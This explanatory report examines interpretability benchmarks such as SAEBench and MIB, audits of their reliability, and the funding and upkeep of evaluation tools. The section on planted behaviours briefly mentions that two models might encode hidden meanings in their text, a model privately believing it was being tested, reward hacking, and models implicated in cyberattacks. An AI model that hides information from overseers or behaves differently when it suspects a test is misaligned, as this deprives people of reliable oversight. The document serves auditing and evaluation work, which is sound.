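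Neuronpedia displays Anthropic's published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, next to graphs for the open model Gemma-2-2b. Visitors can enter a new prompt for Gemma and see whether an explanation still holds, but for Haiku they can see only the prompts that Anthropic published. Testing a new prompt on Gemma doesn't show whether an explanation holds for Haiku, since the two models may well solve the same problem in different ways.

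## Testing whether interpretability benchmarks can tell good methods from bad

Researchers with a working toolkit still have to choose an interpretability method. Several benchmarks rank the methods, but a ranking only helps if it reflects more than chance and the quirks of the test. A close audit of SAEBench, the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, found mixed results on this question.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

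The small open model Gemma-2-2B represents each token with 2,304 activations at each layer, yet it seems to distinguish far more than 2,304 concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this is possible because each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many activations, and only a few concepts are active at once. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network meant to recover those directions.

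Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *h*, whose entries are called *latents*. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from the list:

*h* = ReLU(*W*(enc) *x* + *b*(enc))

*x̂* = *W*(dec) *h* + *b*(dec)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their values. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to minimise

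‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most latents at zero. Researchers call the average number of non-zero latents *L0*, and usually aim for 20 to 200 out of tens of thousands.

Suppose a model had only two activations, with the values 3 and 4, and an SAE could use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations perfectly as 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. The latents add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the third direction. But the model may use the first two directions for separate concepts, and the formula would not reveal the mistake.

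Real SAEs have similar faults. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains that a latent for words that start with S might activate on 95% of them but not on the rest, because more specific latents activate on those words instead. Nobody has a list of a real model's concepts to check against, so researchers test whether the latents behave as true concepts should.

### What SAEBench measures

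SAEBench, released in March 2025, combines eight tests:

| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a latent, then use the description to predict which texts activate it? |
| Sparse probing | Can a simple classifier recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from one or a few latents? |
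| Feature absorption | Does a latent for a general concept fail where a more specific latent has taken over? |
| RAVEL | Can a researcher edit the latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still thinks Parisians speak French? |
| Unlearning | Does suppressing some latents remove hazardous biology knowledge and leave other knowledge intact? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does removing a few latents stop a classifier from judging people's professions by their gender? |
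| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing the latents for one profession damage the recognition of that profession only? |

Loss recovered compares the model's prediction error with the original activations, with the SAE's reconstruction of them, and with zeros in their place. If these errors are 2.0, 2.2 and 10, respectively, the SAE recovers (2.2 − 10) ÷ (2.0 − 10), or 97.5%, of the loss. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good score necessary but not sufficient.

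They ran the tests on over 200 SAEs of seven designs. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of latents from broad to specific, did best on five of the eight tests. But they reconstructed activations less accurately than two simpler designs, TopK and BatchTopK, which keep only the largest latents. A researcher who judged SAEs by reconstruction alone, as was common, would have chosen a different design. No single level of sparsity was best for every test, and the researchers advise against combining the eight results into one score.

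### Circuits and causal variables in MIB

SAEBench can only compare SAEs with each other. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares different kinds of methods on four tasks. The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", do two-digit arithmetic, answer multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answer school science questions. Developers can submit new methods to two public leaderboards, which use hidden test items.

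One leaderboard is for methods that find a *circuit*, the set of components and connections a model uses for a task. A method ranks the connections by importance. The evaluator keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2% and so on up to 100%, and gives the remaining components their activations from a different prompt. For each size,

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) ÷ (whole model − nothing)

where each term is the gap between the scores of two possible answers, and "nothing" means that the evaluator has replaced every component. It is the same calculation as the share of the gap closed in the France and Italy experiment.

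MIB summarises the results with the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where higher is better, and the average distance between that curve and 1, where 0 is best. These measures can disagree. For example, if a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, its faithfulness may rise to 1.2, which improves the first measure but worsens the second.

The most successful method, a variant of *attribution patching*, estimates the effects of all connections at once instead of patching them one by one. Its average distance from 1 was between 0.00 and 0.22, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits, so MIB clearly distinguishes a good circuit-finding method from a useless one.

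MIB's ranking of the better methods is less certain. The benchmark includes one small model that researchers trained to contain a known circuit, so the evaluators could score how well each method identified the true connections. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The winning variant got 0.71 and tied for sixth place out of ten. Patching each connection separately, the best method for GPT-2 on the sentence task, got only 0.28. That method is so slow that the evaluators ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain its poor result. A single small model is weak evidence, but no other model in this track has a known circuit to check against.

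The other leaderboard is for methods that find a *causal variable*, an intermediate quantity that the model may compute. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might store whether it has to carry a one. A method is used to choose the features of the activations that are thought to hold this information. The evaluator then runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces those features with their values from 30 + 47, which involves no carrying. If the choice is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

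These are some of the averages across layers for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Features | Position of the answer (science questions) | Carried one (addition) | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 74 | 54 | 75 |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 69 | 47 | 68 |
| Selected SAE latents | 55 | 38 | 64 |
| The whole activation vector | 47 | 35 | 53 |

The SAE latents did no better than ordinary dimensions, the raw numbers in the activation vector that SAEs are supposed to improve on. The trained directions had an advantage because they learned from examples of the variable. But that doesn't explain the gap between the two middle rows, since the features in both were selected by the same procedure using the same examples.

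The test only covers variables that researchers had already thought of, and it used ready-made SAEs. A low score for every method is also ambiguous. On Gemma-2-2B, no method did better than chance at finding the carried 1 in addition, perhaps because the methods failed or because the model doesn't add by carrying.

### Repeating SAEBench on the same autoencoder

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, which Chanin co-authored, a year after its release. The audit covers five of the original tests and *sae-probes*, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It does not assess loss recovered, absorption or unlearning as measures in their own right.

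SAEBench aimed to make every test deterministic. But a test that always gives the same result with one random seed can give a different result with another, for example because the seed determines which 1,000 latents the test samples. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE, using a different seed each time. The SAE didn't change, so any change in its score is *reseed noise*.

When a researcher runs a test once on each of two SAEs, both scores contain this noise. If *s* is the standard deviation over the five runs, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

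2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93 *s*

The √2 allows for noise in both scores. The 2.78 would be 1.96 if the true standard deviation were known, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it.

| Test | Mean score | *s* | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentangling score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
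| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

For TPP with 50 latents removed, the mean score is 0.094. With a single run of each SAE, we could tell that a rival was better only if it scored more than about 0.083 higher (3.93 × 0.021). It would have to score above 0.177, nearly double the mean.

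As with language models, averaging repeated runs makes smaller differences reliable. By the same formula, five runs of each SAE would reduce the smallest reliable difference for this test from 0.083 to about 0.031. One run takes 20 to 40 minutes on a fast processor, whereas training one of the larger SAEs in the audit took about 12 hours, so there is little reason to rely on a single run. The thresholds are only a guide for other SAEs, because the noise varied by up to a factor of two among the four that Chanin tested.

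### Following the scores through training

A test with little noise can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained four very different SAEs and ran the tests at 28 points during training. The scores should generally rise as an SAE learns, and most did, but two fell:

- TPP rose when the test removed 10 latents or fewer, but fell for all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more.
- SCR fell for two of the four at its usual setting of 10 latents, and for all four at 50 or more.

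A test may be sound even if scores fall as training continues, because longer training could make an SAE worse at separating concepts, for instance by splitting one concept among several latents. But anyone who used these settings to decide when to stop training would stop very early.

The next experiment was closer to researchers' usual practice of comparing small variations on one design. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three random seeds each, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of SAE. That share was more than a fifth for only seven of the 34 scores. (The 34 are mostly different settings of the same few tests.) Four of the seven measure reconstruction or how many latents are in use, and the other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's disentangling score.

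Noise alone would pass that threshold less than once in a thousand tries, so the differences in these seven scores are reliable. Another twelve scores showed weaker signs of a difference, at a level that noise reaches about 2% of the time. Some of those differences are probably real, but the threshold is strict enough to exclude them.

The four SAEs may also have been about equally good in everything except reconstruction, in which case a good test should have shown no difference. So the result doesn't prove that the remaining tests are faulty, but it does mean that they can't guide this kind of choice. The tests also ranked these similar SAEs inconsistently. Across pairs of informative scores, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs.

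### Autoencoders with a known answer

Chanin checked the tests against known answers using SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Some features form trees, in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. An SAE is trained on only the activations, and the evaluator then measures how closely its directions match those of the known features.

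The audit used 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, enough for only the most common quarter of the features. A good test should give higher scores to SAEs with better-matched directions. As a control, the audit tested rarer features, which the SAEs weren't expected to learn, so the correlation between scores and direction match should be near zero or negative for those features.

| Test | Correlation with true quality | Correlation on the control |
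|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combined features | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | – |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | – |

Sparse probing does well. TPP is puzzling at best, and it probably measures something other than true quality. With 500 latents removed, its score falls during training. The score correlates with true quality, so the fall might reflect a real loss, but the correlation is even stronger on the control.

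SCR scores look reasonable with 10 latents removed, except that 11 of the 35 trained SAEs score higher than a perfect SAE, which Chanin built directly from the true features. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tend to score worse. The audit also reports that SCR's correlation fell from 0.90 to −0.10 when the artificial data changed, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, so chance alone could explain the drop.

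Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP, and calls sae-probes the most reliable test in the audit. This test uses more datasets (113) than the older version and also trains its classifiers differently, so the audit can't show how much of the improvement comes from the extra data.

Even sae-probes cannot detect a damaged decoder, because it never uses the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for a real model, so that every latent kept its activity but got the wrong direction, and the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. Sparse probing and automated interpretability also failed to detect the damage. SCR and TPP did detect it, as did RAVEL, whose score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Researchers who drop SCR and TPP should therefore keep RAVEL, especially if they plan to edit a model's activations.

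The synthetic test can't cover automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. The 113 datasets in sae-probes are also real text, so the good result for sparse probing supports that benchmark only indirectly. The artificial activations are sums of directions by design. If real models store some concepts in another form, a benchmark could pass the synthetic test and still give misleading results.

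The audit also weakens SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs, which had led on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The audit didn't cover absorption, and it advises against using SCR and TPP. SCR does provide some support, because SAEBench mainly reported SCR results with 20 latents removed, where the metric's correlation with true quality was still positive.

### Random parts and simple probes

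A benchmark should also give a trained SAE a much better score than one that has learned very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping part of an SAE at or near its random starting values while the rest learned normally. One version fixed the decoder's directions, another fixed the encoder's, and a third let the decoder's move only a limited distance.

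| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small gaps count against the tests, but some of these SAEs were not fully random. In the third version, which came closest to full training on reconstruction and interpretability, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from where it started. That is a lot of freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction that starts unrelated to a concept can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 is a perfect match.

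Chanin's audit supports this reading. An SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted only to have the usual number of active latents, scored 0.745 on sae-probes, compared with 0.881 for the trained SAE. On RAVEL it scored 0.291, compared with 0.697. The tests can therefore detect when an SAE has learned nothing, but they mostly fail to detect when it has learned only part of what it should, which is more common in practice.

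Korznikov and colleagues also trained four SAE designs on artificial data. Three found only 7–9% of the true features while reconstructing 71% of the variation. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. This is good evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well while missing most of the features. The percentages may be too pessimistic, though, because the data packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. Random directions overlap about five times as much in 100 dimensions as in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304, which makes them harder to separate.

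A more practical objection is that researchers often don't need an SAE. To find out whether a model's activations contain a concept, they can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, directly on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on the 113 datasets that sae-probes now uses. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and naming an athlete's sport.

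For each dataset, they imagined a researcher who tries five ordinary kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new data. They then added SAE probes to the choices. The researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse. Adding SAE probes also didn't improve the average result when training examples were few or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, ordinary probes did better when some labels were wrong or the new data differed from the training data.

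The most reliable SAE benchmark therefore measures how well SAEs do a task that other tools usually do better. It can still be used to compare SAEs, but a higher score is weaker evidence that an SAE is more useful.

Supporters of SAEs can reply that a probe only finds concepts someone already has labels for. In their review of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that SAEs can still help with exploration, where nobody has defined the concept in advance. They also attribute some of the disagreement between studies to the choice of baseline. Some studies with positive results compared SAE classifiers with probes that read only the last token of a text, and the SAEs' apparent advantage shrinks against stronger probes that combine information from all the tokens.

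The argument about exploration is reasonable, but most of SAEBench's tests start from concepts that researchers chose beforehand, so a high score is weak evidence that an SAE is useful for exploration. Exploration is also hard to score, because a surprising latent may be a discovery or an accident of training. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of latents recur when researchers train the same SAE from different seeds.

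### Do the benchmarks still fit the field?

Even a reliable benchmark can be out of date. SAEBench's main comparisons use Gemma-2-2B, from 2024, and the smaller Pythia-160M. MIB's models range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Llama-3.1 8B. Testing small models takes less compute, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. For instance, Matryoshka SAEs showed an advantage on SCR with Gemma-2-2B but not with Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

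SAEBench's software is also becoming outdated. Its version of RAVEL is written for Gemma-2-2B, and when Chanin ran it with version 5.6.2 of the Transformers library, every run failed until a patch fixed the hooks. RAVEL is the only one of the four recommended non-reconstruction tests that detects a scrambled decoder, so SAEBench's users have a good reason to keep it working.

The goals of the field have changed as well. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. A year later, Anthropic's team, which used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms inside a model, announced a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety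 immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches fewer problems. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic also increasingly has to explain why a model misbehaved, in incidents that include cyberattacks on real systems. A benchmark for such explanations would have to test whether a method finds what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and neither SAEBench nor MIB was designed for that.

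Researchers are still developing SAEs, and the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new kind that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. But newer methods often come with their own tests. The October issue (2026) describes the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, and reports that it beat two earlier lenses on the team's own evaluations. The code is public, so others can check the result, but MIB was meant to replace comparisons on tests that a method's developers chose.

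### Models with planted behaviours

Some of the newest tools translate activations into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. (Kantamneni also led the study in which simple probes beat SAEs.)

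Like an SAE, the pair learns by reconstruction, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two models could in principle pass information in wording that means something different to a human reader. In tests, the descriptions did become more informative during training, and some indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so. Other methods supported these findings, but they can't be checked against known correct answers about what Claude believed.

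In a planted-behaviour test, researchers train a model to misbehave in some hidden way, then give it to an investigator who doesn't know what they planted. The score depends on whether the investigator finds it. The test resembles Pando, a benchmark in which models are trained to follow a known decision tree, but here the hidden behaviour is the kind of problem a safety team would look for.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated version in which AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the text descriptions did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the training data that had made the model misaligned. Success without that data matters because an agent that can read it may find the behaviour there without learning anything from the activations.

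This is more direct evidence of usefulness than a good SAEBench score, since the task is close to a real audit. But it is uncertain how well the result carries over to other cases, because a planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than one that arose by accident, and many runs on one model can't show whether a tool would find a different problem.

A benchmark of this kind also needs ordinary models with nothing planted in them, because tests on misaligned models alone can't measure how often an agent raises false alarms. Suppose an agent reports a hidden problem in 90% of the models that have one, but also in 50% of those that don't. If one model in twenty has a problem, only about one report in twelve would be correct.

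## Who does the upkeep and who pays

SAEBench's RAVEL test stopped working with a newer version of the Transformers library, and somebody had to patch it. Most published tests eventually need repairs like this, but it is often unclear who is responsible for making them.

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks about upkeep. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the developers worked in industry and one in academia, on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

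Only one of the five developers updated his benchmark regularly. He assumed that models would learn any prompt soon after he published it, so he estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset and treated benchmark development as a recurring cost. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They mostly cited the time and money required and the lack of reward. The developer of the mental-health benchmark also had trouble getting new data. Another had meant to keep improving his, but never found out whether anybody was using it, even after he put it on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference.

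The industry developers also said their own companies tested safety with user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (having testers attack the system) rather than published benchmarks. The companies could keep adapting all three methods.

The interviewers tried to limit the discussion to concept shift and leave contamination aside. The developers brought up leaks and saturation anyway, which suggests they run into those problems more often.

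Five interviews can show that these obstacles exist, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample, finding that four of five developers don't update their benchmarks would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 28% to 99%. This sample wasn't random, because Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media. People who agree to an hour-long interview may care about maintenance more than most, so the true share who update could be even lower than one in five. But the sample could also have missed organisations that pay maintainers. Checking the update histories of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues collected would give a much better estimate, without relying on developers' own accounts.

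### What benchmark users want

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against it. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The sample came partly from personal contacts and was mostly male. All three groups found benchmarks useful for comparing models. A bad score was more likely to stop a model's release than a good score was to get it released.

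People in product and policy work usually wanted more than a comparison, and many built private tests for their own uses. One kept his datasets secret so that models couldn't train on them, but that also means nobody outside the company can use the test.

Together, the two studies suggest that neglect of public benchmarks can reinforce itself. Companies build private tests because the public ones don't suit them, so the developers of the public ones get no feedback and have little reason to improve them. This explanation is only plausible, because neither study followed a benchmark over time. Companies would probably want private tests even if the public ones were perfectly maintained, because a general benchmark can't match how one company's customers use its product.

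Academic researchers often can't publish without public benchmarks, but this demand does little for upkeep, because a researcher who wants to beat an earlier paper's score needs the test to stay as it was. One researcher told Hardy and colleagues that conferences tend to reject papers that offer a new benchmark but no new method, so a PhD student gains nothing from building one. That seems too pessimistic, because the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. But the track is for new benchmarks, so it does little for someone who spends six months repairing an old one.

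### Inspect Evals: from volunteers to approved contributors

Inspect Evals began as a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Vector Institute in Canada and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that managed it. AISI paid for development and maintenance, according to Abbas and colleagues. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported the coordination of the volunteers who wrote many of the evaluations.

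Volunteers added to the maintainers' workload, because the maintainers had to review each submission and then keep it running. By September 2025 the collection had over 90 evaluations, and Arcadia Impact had delivered roughly £110,000 of work under its contracts with AISI. It asked AISI to double its capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. Instead, capacity fell to 1.2, because AISI had budget constraints and a new requirement to include VAT reduced the contract's value. The contract for September to November came to £53,000.

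Arcadia aimed to respond to bug reports and code submissions within three days. It calculated that meeting its targets at least 80% of the time took 68 hours of engineering work (presumably per week), but expected to have fewer than 45. It therefore asked for $50,000 in bridge funding on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects.

The appeal succeeded. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens, gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested funding of hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions.

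The bridge funding brought the budget for the three months to £90,000. At that rate, maintenance would cost about £360,000 a year, or £4,000 for each of the 90 evaluations. AISI now reports funding of £66 million a year and long-term commitments, so maintaining the whole collection would take about half a per cent of its budget.

Later, Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards, said in an online comment that the team was restructuring. Then, from 8 May 2026, outsiders could no longer add new evaluations to the package, though Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still welcomed their bug fixes. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) records that by 25 September the nonprofit Generality Labs was maintaining the package and accepting code only from contributors it had approved.

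The package page doesn't explain the second step, but a likely reason is that coding agents have made submissions quick to write but not to review. Under the guide, contributors already had to check agent-written code themselves and were asked not to let an AI answer the maintainers' comments. The second step should reduce the load on reviewers, but it also turns away the kind of volunteer who built much of the collection. The page doesn't list a funder either, so it is unclear whether the project has found the long-term support that Nanda and Hobbhahn hoped for.

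### TransformerLens: two months at a time

TransformerLens raised money in even smaller amounts. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked on Manifund for $10,000 for two months of his work on the new model loader, and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of the year. One supporter pointed out that over 500 public code repositories relied on the library.

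Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the two months. He disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit from the work. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year. By then version 3 was in beta, but he wanted it to cover everything version 2 could do before the official release.

That release came out on 17 April 2026 under a new maintainer, Jonah Larson, who had taken over in February when Meyer needed to step back. Larson is a software engineer who had worked with Meyer on other projects and had been contributing to TransformerLens since the previous autumn. In his announcement, he thanks Meyer for helping him finish the release. He doesn't mention money, so Meyer's departure may have been unrelated to the end of the funding.

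The handover seems to have gone well, largely because Meyer had brought in a colleague months earlier. Such preparation isn't guaranteed when a project has one main maintainer. Both appeals also relied on Nanda, so if he had lost interest in funding tools, work on two of the most widely used in the field could have slowed in the same year.

### Five ways to organise upkeep

| Maintainer | Independence | Continuity | Cost |
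|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | Depends on their employer | Weak, since they change jobs and subjects | Little money, but a lot of unpaid time |
| Central team | Depends on its funders | Good while the money lasts | About £4,000 per evaluation a year at Arcadia Impact's 2025 rate |
| Government institute | No commercial stake, but needs companies' cooperation to test unreleased models | Long-term budget, but priorities can change | Public money that could also pay for new tests |
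| Industry consortium | Members may make the products it tests | Can outlast any one member | Shared among members |
| Coding agents | The agent's maker may also make the models being tested | Always available, but someone has to supervise | Cheap code, expensive human review |

Projects can mix these arrangements. Inspect Evals has had a central team, government money, volunteers and coding agents at the same time. For tests that many organisations use, a paid central team looks best, provided it has several funders. Arcadia depended mainly on one funder, so a single budget decision cut its capacity by a fifth. For a benchmark with a dozen users, a paid team would be hard to justify, and the author might do better to publish an expiry date.

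A consortium can afford things that a single author can't, such as the 12,000 secret prompts that MLCommons keeps for AILuminate. But its members have to agree on what counts as a failure, and some may have products that would fail the benchmark.

Coding agents are changing the cost of upkeep faster than anything else. Inspect Evals provides ready-made workflows in which an agent records anything it isn't sure about in a separate file for a human to check. Their settings let the agent run tests but not push changes directly to the main branch. The maintainers think agents currently work best paired with a human, which they call "centaur" mode. Larson is building a tool that has Claude draft the adapter for a new model, and hopes eventually to automate the whole job.

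The Inspect Evals workflows were developed with Claude Code, so Anthropic's model helps maintain tests that people use to compare it with its rivals. There is no sign that this has favoured Claude, but having a person or model from outside Anthropic review changes to scorers would be an easy precaution.

### One shared copy or many

The main argument for central maintenance is that it avoids duplicated work. If fifty teams each spend two hours getting the same benchmark to run, about the average that Chu and colleagues found for working code, they spend 100 hours on a job that one maintainer could do once. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* adds that the benefits of a shared framework compound as more developers use it, because they want many of the same features and can share tasks more easily.

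In practice the saving is smaller, because users don't always trust the shared copy. When Arcadia Impact asked for feedback in September 2025, it got detailed answers from six people at AISI and two at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The complaints included crashes, badly configured tools and reward hacking that nobody had noticed. These faults led users to run their own checks, duplicating the work that a shared collection is supposed to save.

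The main risk of sharing one port of a benchmark is that an error in it reaches everyone who uses it. Suppose ten teams each write their own port, and each port has a 10% chance of a serious scoring error. On average, one team gets wrong scores, and its disagreement with the other nine may expose the mistake. If all ten teams use a single port with the same 10% chance of an error, the average number of teams with wrong scores is still one. But the error affects either all of them or none, so comparing their scores with each other won't expose it.

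A shared port should contain fewer errors, since more people look at it. If the chance of an error falls to 2%, the average number of teams with wrong scores drops from 1 to 0.2. That trade-off is good for most purposes, but less comfortable when the test supports a decision about releasing a dangerous model. An AISI staff member quoted in Arcadia's appeal says that CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, so if both institutes got the same surprising score, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. For tests used in such decisions, at least one team should keep an independent version and occasionally compare the results.

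Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that a dominant collection could discourage new kinds of tests or leave important abilities unmeasured. The Inspect Evals Register reduces the concentration because authors now maintain their own code. But if the four developers who never updated their benchmarks are typical, many registered evaluations will get no upkeep.

### Feedback channels and paid repairs

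Li and colleagues want companies to publish outlines of their internal safety tests, and to agree with academics on when a benchmark needs updating or retiring. They also suggest a body such as NIST could collect information about which benchmarks people use and pass it to the developers. These are still proposals, but some maintainers have set up smaller channels of their own.

Generality Labs takes bug reports from anyone. Arcadia interviewed over a dozen evaluation researchers and engineers in June 2025 and requested feedback that September. Larson announced a permanent user survey for TransformerLens. These efforts give the software's maintainers useful information, but the original benchmark's author may still hear nothing.

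A public record of results could help with that. In 2025 Abbas and colleagues proposed a shared database of trusted evaluation logs so that organisations wouldn't have to repeat each other's runs. Every Eval Ever is a partial version of this, where a benchmark's author can see who has reported scores. It can't show tests that companies run privately, the use that Li's developers knew least about.

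Some maintenance is paid, and some of the money comes from companies with a stake in the results. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a client for developing FrontierMath and for a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data. The audit is probably connected with that year's corrections to the benchmark. Those corrections were badly needed, and a company that uses a benchmark heavily has an obvious reason to pay for them. But OpenAI's models are also ranked on FrontierMath, so readers have reason to want an outside check on which answers changed. Epoch does at least disclose the connection in its list of clients.

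Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs in response to the same problem. It compares the transfer to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. The announcement gives no budget for Petri's upkeep. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, also works on Inspect, so trouble there could now affect several tools that AISI relies on.

The largest sum on offer is a $30 million commitment to the Open Benchmarks Grants from Snorkel AI, a company that builds datasets for AI developers. The grants pay for new benchmarks and for attempts to find weaknesses in existing ones. The company doesn't list routine maintenance among the things it funds, so if such a review finds that a third of a benchmark's answers are wrong, the benchmark's developer may need another source of money to fix them.
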